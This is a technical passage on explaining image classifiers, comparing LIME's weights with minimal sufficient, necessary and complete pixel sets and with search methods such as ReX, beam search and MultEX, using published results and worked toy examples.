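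Grey and black fills cause a different error. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) masked parts of a photograph that ResNet-50 labelled "freight car" with a confidence of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey square lowered the confidence to 0.391, while covering the background with random grey superpixels and leaving the car in view lowered it to 0.003. The unnatural pattern of grey patches is the likelier cause of the larger drop, but a user could easily conclude that the background mattered more than the car. Of 100,000 masked versions of 200 pictures, about a fifth had "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom) as their top class.

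A grey fill may also fail to remove the object, because its outline remains. Agarwal and Nguyen obscured the bird in each of 1,000 photographs and ran the Inception-v3 network on the results. The network still classified 26.4 per cent of the pictures correctly when the bird was blurred, 13.3 per cent when it was grey, 8.9 per cent when an inpainting model replaced it with plausible background, and 4.4 per cent when random noise replaced it. Noise hid the bird most effectively on this test, although it looks nothing like a natural background.

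Changing how hidden regions are filled can shrink LIME's highlight from a whole animal to one of its parts. In a picture of a kuvasz, a white dog, grey masking reduced the classifier's confidence to near zero whichever regions it hid, and LIME highlighted different places with each random seed. When the hidden regions were inpainted instead, the confidence usually stayed high unless the dog's eye was missing, and LIME marked the eye on every run.

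Inpainting brought modest gains across 2,000 ImageNet pictures. Agarwal and Nguyen drew a box around the highlighted area and counted an error when it overlapped too little with the labelled box around the object. Inpainting reduced the error rate from 28.05 to 26.55 per cent. This test favours maps that cover the whole object, so a map that marked only the kuvasz's eye would fail. The deletion score is more informative about the network. It is the average confidence in the class as pixels are removed step by step, starting with the most highly ranked, so lower is better. Inpainting reduced this score from 0.136 to 0.117.

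Lindl and colleagues tried the same idea with a newer inpainting model on 100 ImageNet pictures. They cropped each picture to a rectangle around the highlighted area and enlarged the crop. Their score is lower, and therefore better, when the crop is smaller or the classifier is more confident about it. The best of the four versions they tried on these pictures averaged −1.82, against −1.63 for ordinary LIME. If confidence were equal, that difference would mean a crop about 17 per cent smaller, but it is impossible to tell from the averages whether the crops became smaller or the classifier more confident. This version also took about 12 seconds per picture instead of 4, and its rankings varied slightly more from run to run.

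### The classifier may need the whole object

LIME sometimes highlights the whole object because the classifier uses all of it. A user cannot confirm this from LIME's weights alone, as three hypothetical detectors show.

| The detector fires if it sees | Weights of head, body and tail | Fires on the head alone? | Fires with only the head hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head, or the body and tail together | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 | Yes | Yes |
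| All three parts | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | No | No |
| Any one of the three parts | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | Yes | Yes |

A display of positive superpixels looks the same for all three. The detector that needs the whole dog has exactly the same LIME weights as the one that responds to any part of it. Their intercepts differ, at −1/4 and 1/2, but the display does not show them.

Keak found a hint that ResNet-18 uses the overall shape of some animals. For a correctly classified flamingo, LIME's highest weights pointed to the bird's colour and body. Three of the 22 flamingo pictures in the test showed the bird with its wings spread, and the network labelled all three "spoonbill", another long-legged pink bird. If a flamingo's neck or beak were enough for the network, spreading the wings should have made little difference. But three pictures are very few, and two had sky in the background, which may also have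 influenced the label.

### Segments that match human concepts

One remedy for explanations blurred by arbitrary superpixels is to use segments that people would recognise as objects or parts. Knab and colleagues did this with Segment Anything, a large model trained to outline things in pictures. Their method, DSEG-LIME, arranges the outlines in a hierarchy and, in the main experiments, uses only the top level. An airliner is then a single segment, so if any part of it matters, LIME highlights the whole airliner with a clean outline.

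They tested this on 100 ImageNet pictures with the network EfficientNetB4, setting the older segmentation methods to produce a similar number of segments, about 21 per picture. The table gives the results for ordinary LIME with each segmentation. The first three columns of figures count pictures out of 100, and the last gives the average rating from 87 people, who scored explanations of 20 pictures from 1 to 5.

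| Segmentation | Label changes when the highlighted area is hidden | Label stays when only the highlighted area is shown | Label stays on a different background | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSEG | 72 | 77 | 63 | 4.16 |
| Felzenszwalb | 43 | 71 | 29 | 3.25 |
| SLIC | 39 | 74 | 36 | 3.01 |
| Watershed | 44 | 79 | 24 | 2.59 |
| Quickshift | 33 | 68 | 19 | 1.99 |

Hiding the area that DSEG highlighted changed the label far more often than with the other segmentation methods, partly because removing a whole object leaves less evidence than removing some of its pieces. DSEG's explanations were also somewhat larger, with a compactness score of 0.17 against 0.12 to 0.15 for the others (lower is more concise). DSEG had no advantage over Watershed when only the highlighted area was visible, but it had a large advantage when that area was placed on a different background. How well a highlighted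 area works alone therefore depends heavily on what surrounds it.

The ratings measure whether an explanation makes intuitive sense to people for the predicted class. People rated Watershed second worst, although it did best when only the highlighted area was visible. A neatly outlined guitar makes sense for "acoustic guitar" whether the network used the guitar's body, its strings or the player's hand. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation people find intuitive may not reflect how the model works.

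On scanned documents, segments that match human concepts did reveal something about the model. Telnoff and colleagues applied LIME to a ResNet-50 network trained to sort pages into classes such as invoice, budget and form. Many pages in this data set carry identification codes that give away the class, and earlier studies had found that accuracy drops substantially when the codes are obscured. Telnoff and colleagues used text-recognition software to draw a box around each piece of text, and LIME hid or showed one whole box at a time.

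With these boxes, LIME ranked the identification code first on 15 of 60 pages. With SLIC superpixels, the code was among the top five on only 5 of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other 10 was about 39. Telnoff and colleagues think that the superpixels merged the code with the surrounding paper and so diluted its importance. But hiding a superpixel that contains the code and some blank paper still removes the code, so merging alone doesn't necessarily lower the weight. Splitting the code across several superpixels would lower it, as happens with the shape detector, and the code was split this way on at least one of their pages.

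The choice of text boxes as segments assumes that text is what matters, so LIME never hides what lies between them. When Telnoff and colleagues added the rest of the page as one more segment, the deletion score worsened from 0.03 to 0.36. The insertion score, which measures how fast the confidence rises as the highest-ranked regions are restored, fell from 0.76 to 0.18.

Hryniewska and colleagues warn of a similar risk when people draw the outlines by hand, because a person who doesn't notice a lesion, or doesn't expect it to matter, will not mark it. In their survey of 20 people, LIMEcraft scored higher than LIME on every question, and some of the largest differences were on how well the superpixel boundaries were chosen. LIMEcraft also lets users edit the picture, but the participants disagreed about whether this made the model's weaknesses easier to find.

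Recognisable segments therefore make a map more plausible almost automatically, but they reveal more about the model only when they separate things that affect its output differently. A text box can isolate a code from the words around it, but when one segment covers a whole dog, LIME cannot isolate the eye. DSEG-LIME can address this by splitting the most important segments into parts, such as the doors and windscreen of a car, and running LIME again.

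### Checks that separate the model from the method

A user who suspects that the segmentation has enlarged the highlight can cut the highlighted superpixels into smaller ones and run LIME again. If the highlight shrinks to the eye, the rest of the face was highlighted only because it shared a superpixel with the eye. It is better to leave the rest of the picture unchanged, because more superpixels make the results less stable. When Telnoff and colleagues divided the space around their text boxes into ever finer grids, the rank correlation between runs fell from 0.84 to 0.62. If the new weights are all small and similar, this does not prove that none of the pieces matters, because the classifier may need several of them together.

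Changing the fill value tests whether a low weight for the background is real. If the sky has no weight when filled with its mean colour but a large one when filled with grey, the classifier may use the blue, or the grey patches may confuse it, as they did with the freight car. Replacing the sky with trees from another photograph helps to decide between these explanations, because if the label stays the same, the classifier did not need the sky.

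The user can test whether the classifier needs the whole object by showing it one highlighted part alone. If the head alone keeps the label "Labrador", the classifier did not need the body, whatever weight LIME gave it. If the label changes, the result is harder to interpret, because the fill may have caused the change. In the tests by Knab and colleagues, the areas highlighted with Watershed kept the label in 79 pictures with one fill and in only 24 with another, so it is worth trying several fills before concluding that a part is not enough.

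Inpainting is a poor choice for this test. Agarwal and Nguyen kept only the bird in a set of photographs and had their inpainting model fill in the rest. The model had learned to complete backgrounds, and when given only a bird, it added feathers and beaks to the surroundings. A classifier that recognises the bird in such a picture may be responding to these additions.

An ordinary photograph can sometimes replace the masked picture. In one of Keak's examples, LIME's top five segments for "container ship" were all on the stacked containers. Another photograph, taken from above, showed containers but no part of a ship, and the network still classified it as "container ship" with high confidence.

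## Minimal sufficient pixel sets and how they are found

Showing the classifier one highlighted part by itself can test only the segments that LIME happened to use. The methods in this section use the same test to choose the pixels.

### The definition

Chockler and colleagues define a minimal sufficient set for one picture, one classifier and one fixed fill value. A set of pixels S has to meet two conditions:

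1. When the pixels in S keep their original values and all the others take the fill value, the classifier gives the same top class as for the whole picture.
2. No proper subset of S (S with one or more pixels left out) meets the first condition.

A set of pixels is sufficient if it preserves the classifier's top class, even if the confidence is far lower than for the whole picture. If the classifier labels a plain grey picture "bath towel", and removed pixels are filled with the same grey, then every photograph it labels "bath towel" has an empty minimal sufficient set, because the fill alone produces that label.

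A minimal sufficient set need not be the smallest one. In the invented Labrador example, the head alone keeps the label, and so does the body alone. Suppose the head covers 3,000 pixels and the body 9,000, and no smaller part of either keeps the label. Both are then minimal sufficient sets, although the body is three times the size of the head.

### One fill value or every possible value

The definition tests a pixel set with a single filling of the rest of the image. Abductive explanations, also called prime-implicant explanations, come from logic and require the set to pass with every possible filling. Other definitions fall between these two.

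| Values the other pixels may take | Pictures to test for one set |
|---|---|
| One fill value | 1 |
| The fill value or the original value, in every combination | 2^m, if there are m other pixels |
| Any values close to the original ones | too many to test |
| Any values at all | too many to test |

The last two rows require a proof instead of testing. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* with a tiny network whose three inputs are set to 0, 1 and 1. They fix the second and third inputs and let the first take any value from 0 to 1. Passing this range through the network layer by layer shows that the losing class scores between 15 and 22 and the winning class between 46 and 55. The ranges do not overlap, so fixing the second and third inputs guarantees the answer.

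The ranges are exact in that network because all its weights are positive. In a real network they are usually too wide to settle the question, and getting an exact answer is an NP-complete problem, for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. Finding a minimal set takes many such answers, because a program starts with all the inputs fixed and tries to free them one at a time, with a new proof for each. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels requires 50,176 proofs.

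Bassan and colleagues speed this up by merging neurons that behave alike. The smaller network returns a range of scores that encloses the original network's score, so any set sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. The converse does not hold, so they enlarge the smaller network step by step, shrinking the set as they go. They also checked sets from faster methods that offer no proof of sufficiency, and most failed the stricter test.

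The strictest version would probably not suit photographs even if it were easy to compute. It lets the other pixels take any values at all, including values that show a second, larger animal beside the dog or a pattern designed to fool the network. A set that preserves the label in all these cases may have to cover nearly the whole picture. Chockler and colleagues consider the results of such a requirement much less intuitive for images. Allowing only small changes can instead make the set too small. If no small change to the picture alters the label, the empty set is already sufficient.

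### Why showing more can change the answer

Kelly and Chockler show that image classifiers are not monotonic, meaning that adding pixels from the same picture to a set that is sufficient for a label can change the label. ResNet-50 correctly labels their whole photograph of a ladybug, with a confidence of 0.46, and a small set of its pixels is sufficient for that label. Adding a few more pixels from the photograph (10 according to the caption, 20 according to the text) changes the label to "eft", a young newt.

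This can happen because every added pixel affects the scores of all the classes. If "ladybug" is only slightly ahead, a few pixels that raise the score for "eft" more than the score for "ladybug" can put "eft" ahead. A minimal sufficient set therefore guarantees the label for one masked picture, not for every picture that contains the set.

Checking that a set is minimal also becomes harder. Suppose a classifier gives the label when shown pixels A, B and C together, or A alone, but not when shown any two of them. Removing any one pixel from the set of three loses the label, so the set looks minimal, even though A alone is sufficient. The strictest version of sufficiency avoids this problem because it requires the chosen pixels to guarantee the label whatever values the others take. Fixing more pixels then cannot change the label, so trying to free the pixels one at a time is enough to check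 minimality.

### Why nobody computes exact sets

Testing whether a set of pixels is sufficient takes one run of the classifier, but testing whether it is minimal means ruling out every smaller subset. A set of 20 pixels has more than a million subsets, and for a set that covers 3.3 per cent of a 224-by-224 picture, the number of subsets has about 500 digits. Someone with only black-box access must test them all to be certain, since any untested subset might keep the label.

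Deciding whether a given set is a minimal sufficient set is hard in general, even for someone who can look inside the network. Chockler and colleagues prove that the problem is co-NP-complete. Finding one smaller set that keeps the label is enough to show that the given set is not minimal, but there is no known short proof that a set is minimal.

Their argument turns a logical formula into an artificial classifier in which each pixel stands for one variable, true if visible and false if hidden. The classifier gives the label when either the formula is true or all the pixels are visible, but not both. If the formula can never be true, only the complete picture gets the label, so the complete picture is a minimal sufficient set. If the formula can be true, the complete picture is not a minimal sufficient set, because either a smaller set also gets the label or the complete picture does not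 get it. A fast way to recognise minimal sufficient sets would therefore also identify formulas that can never be true, which would prove that P equals NP. This result concerns the worst case, so approximate searches may still work well on ordinary photographs.

### How ReX searches

ReX first estimates how much each pixel matters and then builds a set from the top of that ranking. With its default settings it works as follows:

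1. It cuts the picture into four rectangles at random. Unlike LIME's superpixels, these take no account of colour.
2. It runs the classifier on every combination of visible rectangles. There are 15, and the answer for the complete picture is already known, so 14 remain.
3. It gives each rectangle a responsibility score, which is 1 divided by the number of rectangles in the smallest minimal sufficient combination that contains it. A rectangle that is enough alone scores 1, and two that are enough only together score 1/2 each. According to *You Only Explain Once* (2023), a rectangle with no influence scores 0 and drops out of the search.
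4. It takes the smallest combination that kept the label and cuts its rectangles into four again. If two rectangles are needed together, it leaves one intact while it divides the other, and then swaps them.
5. It stops when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four have the same score.
6. It repeats the whole procedure from 20 random starting cuts and averages the scores. The result is the responsibility map.
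7. Starting from a completely filled picture, it restores the original pixels in order of responsibility until the top class is the same as for the whole picture.

The scores in step 3 follow Chockler and colleagues' definition and worked example. Their pseudocode counts hidden rectangles instead, so a program that follows it literally may produce different scores.

Responsibility distinguishes cases that LIME's weights do not. The table compares the two methods on the three hypothetical dog detectors from earlier, with the head, body, tail and background as the four parts. Both methods give the background zero.

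| The detector fires if it sees | LIME weights of head, body and tail | Responsibility of head, body and tail |
|---|---|---|
| The head, or the body and tail together | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |
| All three parts | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Any one of the three parts | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1, 1, 1 |

A real search has no such convenient parts, so its result depends heavily on where the random cuts fall. If the decisive pixels lie in the middle of the picture and the cuts run through them, all four rectangles may score the same, and that start gives ReX no useful information. Chockler and colleagues show how averaging over several starting cuts helps, using a photograph of a bus with a person blocking the middle. After one starting cut the map is crude. After ten it has two peaks, one on each side of the person, and after a hundred the area around the rear tyre dominates.

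The search also assumes that important pixels lie in rectangles that score well at every stage. This assumption can fail if a few decisive pixels sit among many irrelevant ones, for instance in a picture manipulated to deceive the classifier. Chockler and colleagues did not encounter this problem in practice.

The final set is always sufficient, because ReX stops only when the classifier has given the right label. It may not be minimal, because step 7 only adds pixels. Chockler and colleagues describe the sets as very close to minimal, and point out that they average 3 to 5 per cent of the picture, less than other black-box tools need. This is evidence that ReX includes fewer unnecessary pixels than those tools, but we can't tell how many it includes because nobody knows the true minimum for these pictures.

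### Beam search and the 90 per cent rule

Shitole and colleagues searched their seven-by-seven grid of patches with beam search, which keeps only a few candidate sets of patches at each step. The search starts with the patches that rank highest on an attention map, a rough estimate of where the important regions are. At each step it extends every candidate by one patch, trying the 15 highest-ranked patches not yet included, and keeps the candidates that give the highest classifier confidence. With 15 candidates, this takes 225 classifier runs per step, or about 2,000 for a set of ten patches.

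A candidate set is complete when the network's confidence reaches 90 per cent of its confidence on the full image. For about 80 per cent of the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set, VGGNet reached this threshold with ten patches or fewer, a fifth of the image's area. When Shitole and colleagues instead added patches in the order given by two existing attention maps, the figure was about 50 per cent. Because the patches are coarse, a set includes the whole patch around an eye even if the eye alone would be enough.

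Replacing hidden patches with a blurred copy instead of black let the network recognise more pictures from the same number of patches. Shitole and colleagues suspect that black patches create misleading edges. Blurring may also leave some of the evidence visible, as it did when Agarwal and Nguyen blurred the birds in their photographs. If so, the set looks small partly because the blurred patches still provide evidence.

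A pixel set can pass the 90 per cent rule even when the classifier ranks another class first. If the confidence for the whole picture is 0.30, a region that reaches 0.27 passes, even if another class gets 0.40. This cannot happen when the original confidence is above about 0.56, because 90 per cent of it is then more than half. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, ran the beam search with ResNet-50 and found that the explained class ranked first for 94 per cent of the sets on ImageNet and for 84 and 86 per cent on two other collections of pictures. When they lowered the threshold almost to zero, it ranked first for only 1 or 2 per cent.

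*Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (Rathore and Tadepalli, 2025) uses beam search and the 90 per cent rule to describe what a network needs for a whole class. The method searches over superpixels instead of a grid and names each superpixel by matching it with a similar picture in which people have labelled the parts. A sufficient set then becomes a short list such as "head, wing, beak". For each class, the program picks the list that fits the most pictures, then the one that fits the most remaining pictures, and so on.

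Such lists are easier to read than hundreds of highlighted pictures, but they lose detail. The matching named the right part for about 84 per cent of the superpixels on average. "Wing" may also refer to a single superpixel somewhere on the wing. The list also does not distinguish between bird species, since a head, a wing and a beak may be enough for many of them. Rathore and Tadepalli acknowledge that the same explanation might hold for several classes.

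### One picture, several sufficient sets

In the work by Chockler and colleagues, the responsibility map for a photograph of a starfish has four separate peaks, and each gives a pixel set sufficient for "starfish". In the bus photograph, the rear tyre is enough by itself. ReX also found a set around the front tyre, but that set includes a small rectangle of the rear tyre.

A picture can in principle have an enormous number of minimal sufficient sets. For example, a classifier might answer "green" if at least half the pixels are green. If an all-green picture is tested by replacing the pixels outside a set with another colour, any half of its pixels (rounded up) is a minimal sufficient set. A picture of ten pixels then has 252 such sets, and one of 49 pixels has about 63 trillion. No classifier can have more for a picture of the same size, because a minimal sufficient set never contains another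 one.

Chockler, Kelly and Kroening built MultEX to find several sets in real photographs, using ReX's responsibility map. MultEX places a circular window at random on the picture and hides everything outside it. If the classifier does not give the original label, the window grows, and if that fails, it moves towards an area with higher responsibility. Once the label returns, MultEX builds a smaller set from the pixels inside the window. Finally, it selects as many sets as it can without exceeding the overlap the user allows.

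The table shows how many non-overlapping sets it found in 3,923 ImageNet pictures with ResNet-50.

| Sets found | Pictures, if only the top class counts | Pictures, if the set must also reach 90% of the original confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 52% |
| 2 | 18% | 31% |
| 3 | 27% | 12% |
| 4 | 25% | 3% |
| 5 or more | 22% | 1% |

These are lower bounds, since the search can miss sets. Even under the stricter rule, nearly half the pictures have at least two sets. Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.87 non-overlapping sets per picture for VGGNet, but also that 79 per cent of the pictures had only one, and the two figures are hard to reconcile.

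An extra sufficient set can reveal an error that the first one does not show. ResNet-50 labels one photograph of a tennis player "tennis racket", and MultEX found three sufficient sets in it. Two include part of the racket, each with a confidence of about 0.23. The third shows part of the player's shorts, with a confidence of 0.25. A user who saw only one of the racket sets would conclude that the network had recognised the racket.

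### When the label survives at very low confidence

With 1,000 classes sharing the probability, a class can rank first with very low confidence. Kelly and Chockler show a photograph that ResNet-50 labels "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.60. ReX found a very small set of pixels that keeps the label, but with a confidence of only 0.04. This set meets the definition of sufficient, but it leaves out nearly everything that made the network confident.

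Kelly and Chockler therefore add a threshold, δ (delta). A set is δ-confident if it keeps the top class with at least δ times the original confidence. For the washbasin, this means a confidence of at least 0.30 when δ is 0.5, and at least 0.54 when δ is 0.9. The definition also requires the top class to stay the same, which the 90 per cent rule of Shitole and colleagues does not.

Another option is to use the same confidence threshold for every picture. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, look for minimal sets that reach a confidence of 0.9 or 0.99. With a threshold this high, each set is strong evidence for the classifier's label, but pictures like the washbasin are excluded because even the whole photograph reaches only 0.60.

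A higher threshold generally makes the sets larger and fewer, and the right value depends on the purpose. A user checking whether a scrap of carpet can trigger a diagnosis may want to see every set that keeps the top class, but a confidence of 0.04 is too low for finding out what makes the network confident. It is best to report the confidence with the set, since the highlighted pixels look the same whether it is high or low.

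### How much of the picture different networks need

In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) ran ReX with 15 networks on the same 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They required only that a pixel set get the same top class as the full picture. The table lists one network from each of the five families they compared, with its accuracy on the 500 pictures that had known labels.

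| Network | Average set, share of the picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNext-V2 Huge v1 | 5.0% | 89.0% |
| EVA Giant | 5.4% | 89.4% |
| ViT Large | 9.9% | 90.0% |
| ResNet152-B A2 | 14.4% | 84.2% |
| Inception V4 | 23.0% | 84.0% |

The sets also lay in different places. Kelly and colleagues measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the combined size of the two sets. Between the best networks of the five families, it ranged from 0.14 to 0.30, where 1 means identical sets. The difference in size explains part of this low overlap. Even if the EVA Giant set always lay entirely inside the Inception V4 set, the coefficient would be only about 0.4. But in a picture of a seashell, ResNet152 and another network used regions that did not overlap at all.

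Small sets have at least two possible explanations. The network may rely on very little of the image, and Kelly and colleagues raise the possibility that the large networks are overfitted. Or the network may be better at classifying images in which most of the pixels have been replaced. Inception might need fewer pixels with a different fill value.

A network's family does not determine its set size either. In this study, the vision transformer ViT Large needed less of the image than the ResNets did. Chockler and colleagues also used ReX on ImageNet, but in their experiments a smaller vision transformer needed 17 per cent of the image and ResNet-50 needed 3 per cent.

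Kelly and colleagues suggest that set size could help detect errors, because sets for misclassified pictures were larger by 2.6 per cent of the picture's area on average. Carter and colleagues found the opposite on the small pictures of CIFAR-10, where misclassified pictures had smaller sets at every confidence threshold they tried. The studies differ in their networks, search methods and use of thresholds, so both results may be right. Anyone who wants to use set size as a warning sign would first have to find out how set size relates to errors in their own network.

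### Are tiny pixel sets still explanations?

The most obvious objection to very small sets is that people cannot recognise anything in them. Carter and colleagues reduced CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 1,024 pixels, to 5 per cent of their pixels by repeatedly hiding the one whose loss reduced a network's confidence least. A ResNet18 network classified 94.8 per cent of the reduced pictures correctly, compared with 95.2 per cent of the complete ones. Four people who tried to classify 100 such reduced pictures were right 19.2 per cent of the time on average. Guessing would give 10 per cent, and people classify about 94 per cent of the complete pictures correctly.

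On ImageNet, the pixel sets that Inception v3 classified with at least 0.9 confidence covered 9 per cent of the image on average and often missed the object. The pixels for "pizza" were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, and those for "traffic light" were in the sky. Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for cases where a network classifies an image with high confidence from pixels that mean nothing to a person.

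One objection is that an explanation has to report what the network responds to. If a few meaningless pixels are enough for a confident answer, a method that highlights the whole traffic light instead will reassure users who ought to be worried. This is a good argument for showing such sets to people who test or choose networks, but it does not make the sets easier to understand. Kelly and colleagues mostly avoid the word "explanation" for their own sets.

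A second, more serious objection is that a picture with 95 per cent of its pixels replaced is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's answer may have no bearing on how it handles ordinary photographs. Chockler and colleagues argue that a partly covered picture is a valid input because objects in real photographs often block each other. But a typical ReX set leaves almost nothing visible, whereas most of a bus is still visible when a person stands in front of it.

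Carter and colleagues tested whether the chosen pixels carry information about the class by training new networks on the reduced pictures. New ResNet18 networks trained on the chosen 5 per cent of pixels classified 95.0 per cent of reduced test pictures correctly, compared with 51 per cent for a random 5 per cent. So the chosen pixels are related to the class. However, the network that chose them received the whole picture as input, so their positions may themselves indicate the class, even if their colours contain little information about it.

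The sets are also specific to the network they come from. A second ResNet18, trained in the same way on complete pictures, classified 25.8 per cent of the first one's reduced pictures correctly. A sufficient set therefore does not show what goldfinches or traffic lights look like to networks in general.

Training can change how many pixels a network needs. Carter and colleagues randomly removed a fifth of the pixels from every picture, both in training and in use, and the minimal sufficient sets became larger. For ResNet18, accuracy on blurred and otherwise damaged pictures rose from 75.1 to 80.4 per cent, while accuracy on clean pictures fell by about one percentage point. Averaging several networks also gave larger sets. These results support the view that set size reflects a real property of a network and can matter outside the experiment.

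The location of the pixels is less certain, because when a picture has many sufficient sets, the search method determines which one is found. For one network, the pixels selected by Carter and colleagues clustered along the bottom edge, which they traced to how their program broke ties. Their faster method, which they used for ImageNet, favoured the edges on CIFAR-10 as well. They took the many edge pixels on ImageNet as a sign that the network relies heavily on backgrounds, but the method may have contributed. ReX searches by dividing rectangles, and its sets almost always overlap the outline a person would draw around the object.

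## What positive weights do not say about sufficiency and necessity

Finding a sufficient set means finding at least one masked picture that the classifier gives the original label. A LIME weight is an average over hundreds of masked pictures, and two classifiers can have the same averages even if they respond very differently to individual pictures.

### Two detectors with the same weights

Suppose a picture has three superpixels, A, B and C. An all-three detector fires only if all of them are visible, and an any-one detector fires if at least one is. As with the dog detectors earlier, each superpixel has a LIME weight of 1/4 in both cases, and only the intercepts differ. R² is 0.43 for both detectors, so it doesn't help a user tell them apart either.

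Of the eight possible masks, the all-three detector fires only on the one that shows everything, and the any-one detector fires on all but the one that hides everything. When all masks count equally, the weight of A is the mean score on the four masks that show A minus the mean score on the four that hide it.

| Detector | Mean score with A visible | Mean score with A hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
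| All three | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Any one | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The 0 means that the all-three detector never fires without A. The 1 means that A is always enough for the any-one detector. Subtracting one mean from the other loses both facts. A user who kept LIME's masks and scores can calculate both means for every superpixel without running the classifier again, but a sample of 1,000 masks cannot prove that a superpixel is always enough.

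Covert and colleagues show that, with equal mask weights, LIME's weights are Banzhaf values, which measure voting power. Suppose a committee has three members. If a proposal needs all three votes, a member's vote decides the outcome only when the other two vote yes, and if it needs just one, only when the other two vote no. When members vote at random, each case occurs a quarter of the time, so the member has the same Banzhaf value under both rules.

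LIME's default proximity weights favour fuller pictures, in which the other superpixels are more often visible. This raises the weights for the all-three detector and lowers them for the any-one detector. If A, B and C are the only relevant superpixels among 60, their weights become about 0.26 for the all-three detector and 0.24 for the any-one detector. In a picture with only three superpixels, they become 0.55 and 0.0004. But A, B and C still have equal weights for each detector, so a display that doesn't show the size of the weights looks the same for both. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) gives another sign that the defaults stay close to the equal-weight case, because at LIME's default width, a change in the classifier's scores can affect LIME's weights about as much as it can affect Banzhaf values.

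### Necessary and complete sets

Kelly and Chockler define necessary and complete sets as well as sufficient ones. A necessary set is a minimal set of pixels that, when hidden with the rest of the picture visible, changes the top class. A complete set keeps the class when shown alone and changes it when hidden, and no smaller part of it does both. The table applies these definitions to superpixels and adds a detector that fires if at least two are visible.

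| Detector | LIME weight of each superpixel | Minimal sufficient sets | Necessary sets | Complete sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1/4 | A, B and C together | A alone, B alone, C alone | A, B and C together |
| At least two | 1/2 | any two | any two | any two |
| Any one | 1/4 | A alone, B alone, C alone | A, B and C together | A, B and C together |

The weights are highest for the detector that needs two superpixels, so they do not rise or fall steadily with the number needed.

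The all-three detector's sufficient sets are the any-one detector's necessary sets, and vice versa, because the two detectors are mirror images. Every detector has a mirror image, which fires on a mask exactly when the original does not fire on the opposite mask. Swapping visible and hidden reverses the sign of every LIME weight, and swapping firing and not firing reverses it back. If all masks are weighted equally, a detector and its mirror image therefore have the same LIME weights, although the sufficient sets of one are the necessary sets of the other.

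The dog detector that fires on the head, or on the body and tail together, has weights of 3/4 for the head and 1/4 each for the body and tail. A second detector that fires only when the head appears with the body or the tail has the same weights. The head is sufficient but not necessary for the first detector to fire, and necessary but not sufficient for the second.

A detector and its mirror image have the same complete sets, because the definition includes both tests. A map of the whole object can therefore match a complete set without showing which parts are enough. For the all-three and any-one detectors, the positive superpixels are exactly the complete set. For the dog detector, the map covers more than a complete set needs, since the head and body together are already complete, and so are the head and tail.

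Kelly and Chockler say that sufficient, necessary and complete sets always exist because the whole picture qualifies. For necessary and complete sets, this assumes that the classifier assigns a different class when the fill replaces every pixel. If it assigns the original class instead, the whole picture does not qualify.

Their program looks for a complete set by taking pixels in order of responsibility and building two pictures at once. One shows only the pixels chosen so far, and the other shows everything else. The program stops when the classifier gives the first picture the original label with enough confidence and gives the second a different label. Like ReX, it only adds pixels, so the result may be larger than necessary.

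In the washbasin photograph, the classifier's confidence was about 0.76 on the complete set alone, compared with 0.60 on the whole picture. Hiding the complete set changed the label to "toilet seat". Kelly and Chockler then added more pixels, which they call adjustment pixels, until the confidence matched that of the whole photograph to four decimal places. The program adds the pixels of lowest responsibility first if the confidence on the complete set is too high, and those of highest responsibility first if it is too low. Restoring the washbasin's original confidence took 82 per cent of the picture.

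The adjustment pixels lowered the confidence in "washbasin", yet ResNet-50 labelled them "washbasin" when given them alone. Whether pixels support a class or reduce its confidence can therefore depend on the context, which a single weight cannot express.

### Reading a sufficient set off a linear surrogate

If the surrogate reproduces the classifier exactly, LIME's weights do determine the sufficient sets, provided that the user also knows the intercept and the score needed for the label. Suppose a classifier has two classes and gives a label when its score is above 0.5. The surrogate is exact, with an intercept of 0.10 and these weights:

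| Superpixel | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME weight | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.04 | −0.12 |

The whole picture scores 0.67. Adding superpixels to the intercept in descending order of weight until the total passes 0.5 gives a smallest sufficient set. The total rises from 0.10 to 0.40 with A and to 0.60 with B, so A and B together are sufficient. No single superpixel is, because even A, which has the largest weight, only brings the total to 0.40.

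This result holds when everything else is hidden. If E becomes visible, the total drops to 0.48 and the label changes. To find a set that works whatever else is visible, the user has to assume that every superpixel with a negative weight is visible. The total then starts at −0.02, and adding A, B and C in turn raises it to 0.28, 0.48 and 0.63, so this stricter kind of sufficiency requires all three.

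*Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) proves that adding features in this way always gives a smallest set of the stricter kind for a linear classifier with two classes. The method takes little more time than sorting the features. The paper's version also covers features that can take other values instead of being hidden, by comparing the contribution of each feature's actual value with that of its worst possible value.

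One example is a classifier that predicts whether a listener is young or older based on which of four radio stations they like. One listener likes stations 1 and 3 and dislikes stations 2 and 4. The classifier gives this listener a score of 2.56, and any score above zero means "young".

| Answer | How much more it contributes than the worst possible answer |
|---|---|
| Likes station 1 | 6.43 |
| Dislikes station 2 | 5.90 |
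| Likes station 3 | 0.00 |
| Dislikes station 4 | 2.49 |

Liking station 3 already counts against "young", so the opposite answer could only raise the score. With the worst answer for every station, the score would be 2.56 − 14.82 = −12.26. Restoring the answers for stations 1 and 2 raises it by 12.33 to 0.07, so those two answers are just enough to guarantee "young". The method can also list the other sufficient sets one at a time, with a short wait for each.

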